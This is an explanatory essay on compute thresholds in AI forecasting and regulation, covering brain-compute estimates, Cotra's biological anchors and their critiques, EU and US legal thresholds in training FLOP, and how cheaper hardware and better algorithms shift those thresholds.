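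Forecasters also allowed different prices for the machine, which brought their dates closer together. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁸ is 10,000 times Moravec's, but they allowed $1 million for the machine and he allowed $1,000. Their target per dollar is 10¹² FLOP/s, about ten times his 10¹¹ instructions per second. Kurzweil's target per dollar is the highest of the three, at 10¹³, although his estimate of the brain's computing power is a hundredth of Sandberg and Bostrom's.

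Grace calculated that renting the hardware for Sandberg and Bostrom's three plausible levels would have cost about $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour in 2015. She expected prices to fall tenfold every four years, so the machines would compete with a person paid $100 an hour in 2027, 2043 and 2055. If computing power per dollar grew 49% a year instead, the dates would be 2032, 2055 and 2073, which are 5 to 18 years later.

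### Running a mind and training one

These estimates are all for running a mind, so they are in FLOP/s. Modern AI systems must also be trained, which requires running the system many times while adjusting it. Carlsmith gives the example of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which played about 5 million games in training. The threshold for training is therefore a total number of FLOP.

Moravec expected factories to train robot programs on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, then copy the results into every robot. But his threshold of 100 million MIPS covers only the robot's computer.

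Training a system can cost far more than running it. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and reaches 40% of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity. A dollar then buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and running a system at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost about $5 an hour. If training took the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain would perform in 32 years at that speed, it would cost $1.4 million. But a training method that learns much less efficiently than a child could need many orders of magnitude more operations.

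### Biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used the training threshold to forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, to estimate how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020.

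| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | as much computation as one brain performs by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
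| Neural network, long horizon | feedback after days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | as much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low. The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A program that predicts the next word gets this feedback immediately, while for one that learns to run long research projects, the feedback might come only when each project ends. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. She set the lifetime anchor well above a direct count of the brain's operations, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's.

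She then estimated how much computation the largest developer could afford in each year, combining three trends:

- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling a millionfold.
- From 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the richest country.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

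The chance that training is affordable by a given year is the share of the combined distribution that lies below what the developer can afford that year. While all three trends continue, the affordable amount grows about 2.5-fold a year, or tenfold every 2.6 years, so the hundred-thousandfold gap between the short and long horizons would close in 13 years. The highest targets take much longer, because by then spending has reached its limit and prices may have stopped falling. Cotra estimated an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

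The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model mostly restates its assumption that Moore's law will continue, since enough growth will make any amount of computation affordable, even a rerun of evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, replies that the model is still useful for calculating when this happens. The objection also overstates Cotra's assumptions, because she limited the fall in prices. But it is right that the trends matter more than the anchors. According to Astral Codex Ten, dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the dates.

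*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the training requirement, whose distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on the trends in prices, algorithms and budgets.

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median to about 2040. Her main reason was that she no longer thought a transformative model must do almost everything a remote worker can. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, which would quickly lead to the rest. This requires a smaller model, and probably one that can learn from quick feedback. She also found that she had underestimated the computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, but she kept the 2.5-year halving time for prices. On the price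 trend alone, correcting that error makes the forecast about eight years earlier. In her full model, where algorithms and budgets also grow, the correction makes it about two and a half years earlier.

The error in her estimate of algorithmic progress was more serious. Astral Codex Ten draws on John Crox's evaluation of a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, another forecaster. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computing power, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's data, it grew 10.7-fold. Their estimates for price and spending were close, but algorithms had improved by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition and had deliberately assumed slower progress than it found.

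A gap of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 22 years to close at the expected growth rate and 12 years at the measured rate. If computing power per dollar grew 49% a year while budgets and algorithms stayed the same, closing the gap would take 69 years. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the forecast date was 2030.

### Thresholds in law

A legal threshold is fixed and known, unlike the computing power needed to match the brain. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. The duties took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable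 the Commission could fine developers from August 2026.

American rules have used a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, also uses 10²⁶ and counts later rounds of training towards the total. It adds stricter duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

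When the EU was drafting its AI Act, few models came near the Act's compute threshold. Epoch AI notes that training Google's 2022 model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. It also reports that training compute for the largest runs grows fivefold each year. At that rate, a successor to a model like PaLM would exceed the threshold within a year.

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP isn't expensive by the standards of large AI companies. At 40% of peak speed it takes about 7 million H100-hours, so it costs $14 million at $2 an hour, and each extra dollar on the hourly rent adds $7 million. The estimate covers only the final run, without staff, data or failed experiments. The American threshold costs ten times as much. If rents fall as fast as computing power per dollar rises, the cost of meeting each threshold will fall as follows:

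| Run | Cost in 2026 | $1 million at 49% a year | $1 million at 37% a year | $1,000 at 49% a year | $1,000 at 37% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | 2033 | 2035 | 2050 | 2057 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million | 2039 | 2042 | 2056 | 2064 |

The dates for $1,000 are doubtful because of the energy limit. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s at rated power would cost about $490,000. With chips 207 times as efficient, the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would still cost about $2,400. Getting the whole run down to $1,000 would require cheaper electricity, lower precision or a different kind of chip. Lower precision is the easiest of these, and the Act counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one.

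### Who reaches the threshold next

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling compute costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model of a given performance, and the performance effect is that each developer can train a better model with the same budget. Suppose one developer can spend $14 million on a training run and another $1.4 billion, which now buys them 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. After about six years of 49% annual growth in compute per dollar, they could afford 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP, and a third developer with $1.4 million could afford 10²⁵. Crossing the 10²⁵ threshold would cost a tenth as much, but the richest developer could still afford a hundred times as much compute as the second.

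Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing biological weapons, to appear first in the largest developers' models and spread later. The largest developers have also raised their spending faster than others, which widens their lead. The lead matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can gain little. When a developer publishes its model, others can immediately use it without paying to repeat the training.

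Better algorithms speed up the spread. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall. Hardware that doubled its performance per dollar every two years, the rate Pilz and colleagues use, accounts for a factor of 4. Algorithms that halved the computation needed every nine months account for a further factor of 40. Together they explain most of the fall.

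Better algorithms can bring a model of a given capability below a legal threshold set in FLOP, while cheaper computing makes it more affordable to train. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year and computing power per dollar grows 49% a year, then in less than two years a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would cost $1 million to train. It would take only about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the Act's presumption would no longer cover it. Without algorithmic progress, the same model would stay above the threshold however cheap it became.

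Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. Lawmakers who want to catch new dangers where they first appear have reason to raise it. Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. A fixed threshold will cover more and more developers who are well behind the largest ones. To keep pace with fivefold yearly growth, lawmakers would have to raise the threshold tenfold about every 17 months.

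But a model doesn't become less dangerous because more capable ones exist. Raising the threshold would release developers from duties just as more of them, including careless or malicious ones, became able to train such models. If the aim is to cover every model above a given capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. That would also cover many harmless models, and small developers would bear much of the burden. A fixed threshold is at least easy to plan for, because developers can work out before a training run whether they will cross it.

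The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but a single threshold can't both rise with the compute the largest developers use and fall as a given capability takes less compute to reach. Separate rules could handle the two changes. The largest runs could face a threshold that rises with the frontier, while capability tests could be used to determine which cheaper models need controls. The Act already partly does this, because the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users.

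## Whether reaching a compute threshold brings the capability

In a forecast, crossing a compute threshold matters only if that much computing power brings the capability the forecaster has in mind. Legal thresholds differ because lawmakers have attached duties that apply once a developer crosses them. Evidence from several fields shows that more computing power improves performance once people have a program that can use it. The evidence that any particular amount is enough for human-level AI, or necessary for it, is much weaker.

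### Computing power and performance in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of computing power and results in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field they fitted the line

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

in which b is the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power.

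| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | error falls by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP's offshore wells) | success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% |

A player who leads an opponent by 242 points in the Elo rating system scores about 80% against them. The results for chess and weather are the most convincing. The protein result comes from five programs, because hardly any of about 200 papers reported the computing power used. The oil result covers one company, after the researchers dropped three others for lack of usable data.

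Computing power at the American weather agency grew by about 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, or 8.1 orders of magnitude between 1972 and 2017. At a third of a degree per order of magnitude, this growth accounts for 2.7 of the 2.8 degrees by which the three-day forecast error fell. This trend can't continue forever, because nine more tenfold increases would bring the error to zero, and no forecast can be perfect.

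Performance rises with the logarithm of computing power because each improvement multiplies the computation needed, as in exhaustive search. If a chess player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. If computing power per dollar grew 49% a year, a chess program on a fixed budget would gain about 42 Elo points a year. At the 3% growth that Coyle and Hampton found for recent CPUs, it would gain three.

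Chess also provides an example of a compute threshold that worked. The engineers who built IBM's Deep Blue expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed and used this to plan the hardware that beat Kasparov. They already had a chess program and a rating scale for measuring how much it had to improve. But these thresholds are rough. The fitted line for chess reaches 2,800 points, about Kasparov's level, at 13 million positions a second, while Deep Blue examined 200 million. Individual programs are typically 180 points off the line, equivalent to a factor of 5.5 in computing power.

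The regressions probably overstate hardware's contribution. Programs improved during the same years as computers, and a line fitted to computing power alone can't separate the two effects. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess to computing power and only 12% to everything else, including better algorithms. Yet they also cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. They reply that experiments in each field show that computing power improves results. Forecasters at the weather agency, for example, let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether the forecast gets better. But such experiments don't show that computing power caused 88% of the progress in chess.

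### Hardware without the right program

In all five fields, researchers already knew how to turn extra computation into better results. Nobody knew how to do this for human-level AI when Moravec and Kurzweil made their forecasts. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) makes this objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, in an imagined conversation with Moravec set in 1988. In his book of that year, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and therefore expected strong AI at about the same time. Yudkowsky grants that the hardware arrived on time, but strong AI did not arrive with it. He dates the hardware to 2008, though it probably came earlier, since the fastest computer of 1997 was already within a factor of seven of Moravec's figure.

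In Yudkowsky's account, the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about making minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. If C(t) is the available computing power and K(t) is the state of knowledge in year t, AI becomes possible when

C(t) ≥ H(K(t))

where H is the threshold, which falls as knowledge grows. Forecasters have a graph of C, only rough measures of K, and almost no information about H. Yudkowsky argues that not knowing any one of these is enough to ruin the forecast.

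He also denies that the brain's computing power is the minimum a mind needs. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second can involve only about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can perform a billion steps in sequence each second, and some calculations that need a vast network when done in parallel would take far fewer operations when done in sequence. This is a good reason to think a mind could run on less computing power than the brain uses, but it doesn't show how much less.

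The nematode worm is a small test of the hardware premise. It has about 300 neurons, and biologists have mapped all the connections between them. At Moravec's allowance of 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, simulating it would take 0.3 MIPS, which AI researchers had by about 1960. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, point out that nobody had yet used the map to make a simulated worm crawl or eat. Researchers lacked knowledge of what each neuron does, which faster computers don't supply.

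The main reply is that computing power can partly replace knowledge. Developers of modern AI systems don't write down how to translate or prove theorems. They choose a network and a training procedure, and the computation adjusts the network until it performs well. Astral Codex Ten attributes the progress since 2020 mainly to larger training runs and finds no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected. It counts only two breaks in the trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and models began to handle longer tasks around 2024, when developers let them use more computation on each answer. This is evidence against the strong version of the objection, which holds that more hardware would achieve little until someone discovered how intelligence works.

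Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which published Cotra's report on biological anchors, says in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's criticism is aimed at assumptions the report explicitly does not make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he accepts that the framework puts too much emphasis on computing power but argues that it still gives useful bounds. For example, if known training methods would produce transformative AI with 10³⁵ FLOP, it should arrive no later than someone can afford such a run, and a better method would only bring it forward. This bound holds only if known methods would succeed with that much computation, which is the premise in dispute.

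AI training has already reached one brain-based compute threshold without matching human abilities. Google trained PaLM in 2022 with as much computation as a brain performs in about 80 years, using Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but PaLM could not do most of what an adult can do. Cotra was therefore right to set her lifetime anchor well above a direct count of the brain's operations, though she had to judge how far above without data.

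### Computing power that AI researchers did not get

A prediction based on a correct threshold will still get the date wrong if the people who could use the hardware don't have it. Moravec blames this for much of AI's slow start. In the three decades to 1990, the computing power available to AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS, while computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful.

In the 1950s the few AI laboratories had the largest computers of the time, such as the IBM 704, which provided a good fraction of a MIPS. Early reasoning and translation programs disappointed their backers, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the American government kept paying for medium-sized machines in case AI suddenly succeeded. Military support shrank as the Vietnam War ended, and most researchers spent the 1970s on ageing PDP-10 computers with just under 1 MIPS. Funding recovered somewhat in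 the 1980s, but more groups shared it. They bought $100,000 Vax computers and later $10,000 workstations, with no gain in power. In 1990 the price of 1 MIPS reached $1,000. Researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper, so further progress in hardware gave them more power.

Moravec says results followed quickly as that power grew. When common computers reached 10 MIPS in the late 1980s, programs could read most printed text using rules people had written for letter shapes. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, so the same run would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

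Chess was the main exception to the freeze, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. The number of positions the best programs examined grew ten-million-fold in forty years. At 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase, that growth would add about 1,700 points, most of the distance from a beginner to a world champion. The contrast with the rest of AI supports the premise that computing power matters. But chess also has exact rules and a clear measure of success, so it might have progressed faster than vision or translation even on equal hardware.

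The history is stronger evidence against the forecast than against the premise, because even a correct forecast of computing power per dollar would have greatly overestimated the power of AI programs in 1990. In the 2020s, such a forecast would have underestimated it, because AI developers have raised their spending much faster than computing prices have fallen.

### A threshold that falls

Better algorithms lower the amount of computation that a given task needs, so a threshold based on today's methods soon becomes too high. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly the cost of running language models fell between April 2024 and late 2025. They used three benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), which cover difficult science questions, competition mathematics and repairs to software. For each model they multiplied the number of tokens,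 or fragments of words, that it read and wrote during the test by the price per token. They then fitted

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × (score) + β₂ × t

with the score on a scale that stretches out values near 0 and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

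Some of this fall came from cheaper hardware and some from competition between sellers. To limit the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room for a large markup. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, the same factor that Astral Codex Ten reports for training. Their estimate is rough, and the results on the software test, which had only 21 data points, are compatible with no fall in cost.

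If better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of 3 a year, an estimate based on the algorithms of 2020 is about 700 times too high by 2026. If this continues alongside 49% yearly growth in computing power per dollar, the time needed to close a thousandfold gap falls from 17 years to less than five. Falling thresholds therefore strengthen the claim that computing power will eventually be sufficient, but they also make the date depend mainly on algorithms.

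The rate of decline also varies. Among models with the highest scores on the science test, the cost of a given score fell 31-fold a year, but among those with the lowest scores it fell only 1.7-fold. Astral Codex Ten cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress differed by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Cotra had relied on a study of an easy task, matching an image classifier from 2012. Developers in 2019 could do this with a 44th of the original computation, but researchers had probably already found most of the simple improvements. Researchers can measure the fall in cost only for tasks that some system can already do, so for abilities that no system has yet, nobody can observe the threshold or how fast it is falling.

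Although a given level of performance became cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on new models stayed flat or rose, reaching thousands of dollars for some models on the software test. Developers had used the savings to get higher scores, with larger models that wrote much longer chains of reasoning before answering. New abilities therefore tend to appear first at a high price, which supports Grace's objection to Moravec's $1,000 limit.

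### How much came from cheaper computing

A multiplicative trend splits into parts on a logarithmic scale. If training computation grows fivefold a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.4-fold, the share that comes from cheaper computing is

ln 1.4 / ln 5 = 0.21

or about a fifth. Older figures in Pilz and colleagues give a quarter, with training computation doubling every six months and computing power per dollar every two years. The table uses Epoch AI's growth rates for 2026 and adds a factor of 3 for algorithms.

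| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of growth in training computation | Share with algorithms included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 1.49 | 24% | 15% |
| Higher spending | 3.5 | 76% | 46% |
| Better algorithms | 3 | not counted | 40% |

The shares in the last column are rounded. Over ten years at these rates, cheaper computing would multiply training computation by 54, and higher spending would multiply it by about 275,000.

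The split may understate the effect of prices, because developers might have spent less if each dollar had bought less. Even so, recent AI progress supports the view that large amounts of computation bring new capabilities, but gives much less support to the argument that cheaper computing brings them on a predictable date, because three-quarters of the growth in computation came from developers choosing to spend more.

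### The argument against transformative AI by 2043

Slow price declines can also support a very pessimistic forecast. In an entry to a contest run by Open Philanthropy, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AI by 2043. They define transformative AI as systems, including robots, that do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list ten events that must all happen and multiply their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones. The least likely, at 16%, is that the computing for one human-equivalent worker will cost less than $25 an hour.

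They start this step with a high estimate of the brain's computing power, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. They multiply the lower figures of Carlsmith and Cotra by about 1,000, because an artificial network needed about 1,000 units to reproduce the behaviour of one real neuron. They multiply by another 100 because a neuron in effect decides about 100 times a second whether to fire, even if it fires only once. At their optimistic price of $2.50 an hour for an H100 that performs 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, matching the brain would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023. They expected computing power per dollar to improve 10- to 100-fold in time, so most of the required 100,000-fold cost reduction would have to come from AI that needs far less computation than a brain.

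Since 2023, hardware has improved faster than they assumed. They estimated growth of about 27% a year, which gives a 38-fold gain over 15 years. Epoch AI's data on purchases show growth of 40 to 49% a year up to the end of 2025, depending on the method. Over 15 years, those rates would give gains of 155 to about 400 times. Two and a half years of data can't establish a 15-year trend, and higher memory prices in 2026 have probably slowed the growth.

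Their argument about energy holds up better. They calculate that a system running at 10²¹ FLOP/s on H100s would use $100,000 of electricity an hour. Ho and colleagues estimated that the present technology could make chips at most 207 times as efficient, which would still leave a bill of nearly $500 an hour. If a worker really needed that much computation, cheaper chips would not be enough.

But the 16% depends mostly on how much computation an AI worker needs, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit they know very little about this. They give equal chances to ten values from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Even if a thousandfold improvement in hardware were certain, the probability of the cost step would rise only to 30%. They also count as failures several combinations of hardware and requirements in which the cost comes to exactly $25 an hour. Counting these as successes would raise the 16% to about 25%.

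The conclusion is even less sensitive, because the cost step is only one of ten. If that step were certain, the joint probability would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. The other nine steps reflect doubts about algorithms, cheap robots, war and regulation, and one of them is finding a way to train AI systems faster than people learn, which has an estimated 40% chance. The rate of price decline alone therefore can't establish or refute the forecast.

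### What the systems of 2026 show

By 2026 AI systems could do many tasks with far less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to the brain, so the high estimates of the brain's computing power are not a requirement for those tasks. A language model performs roughly two FLOP per token for each parameter, or adjustable number, that it uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and generates 100 tokens a second therefore runs at about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is at least five million times less than their estimate for the brain and below the lowest value they considered for an AI worker. This model size is an illustration, because developers of the leading models seldom publish their sizes.

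The range of those tasks has grown quickly. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers its current tasks unreliable for measurements in that range. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, computing power per dollar spent on AI chips rose only about 2.5-fold. Spending and the computation used for each answer also grew, and algorithms improved, so the increase in task length can't show what cheaper computing alone would have achieved.

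These systems arrived in the 2020s, when Moravec expected suitable hardware, but they do not clearly confirm his forecast. He reasoned from a $1,000 computer as powerful as a brain, while developers trained these systems in large data centres at a cost of many millions of dollars. Moravec also expected machines to match people at different times in different skills, first in arithmetic, later in chess and proving theorems, and last in movement, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people. If he is right, a forecaster cannot learn most of what they want to know from a single threshold for human-level AI. A model that works for hours on software may still lack the skills needed in a factory or a nursery, however much computing power it has.

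Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance on a direct measure, such as predicting the next word, from its capabilities, meaning the problems it can solve in practice. Performance improves smoothly with computation, so developers can forecast it fairly well before a training run. But a capability such as solving programming problems may appear abruptly, and nobody can reliably predict how much computation it will take.
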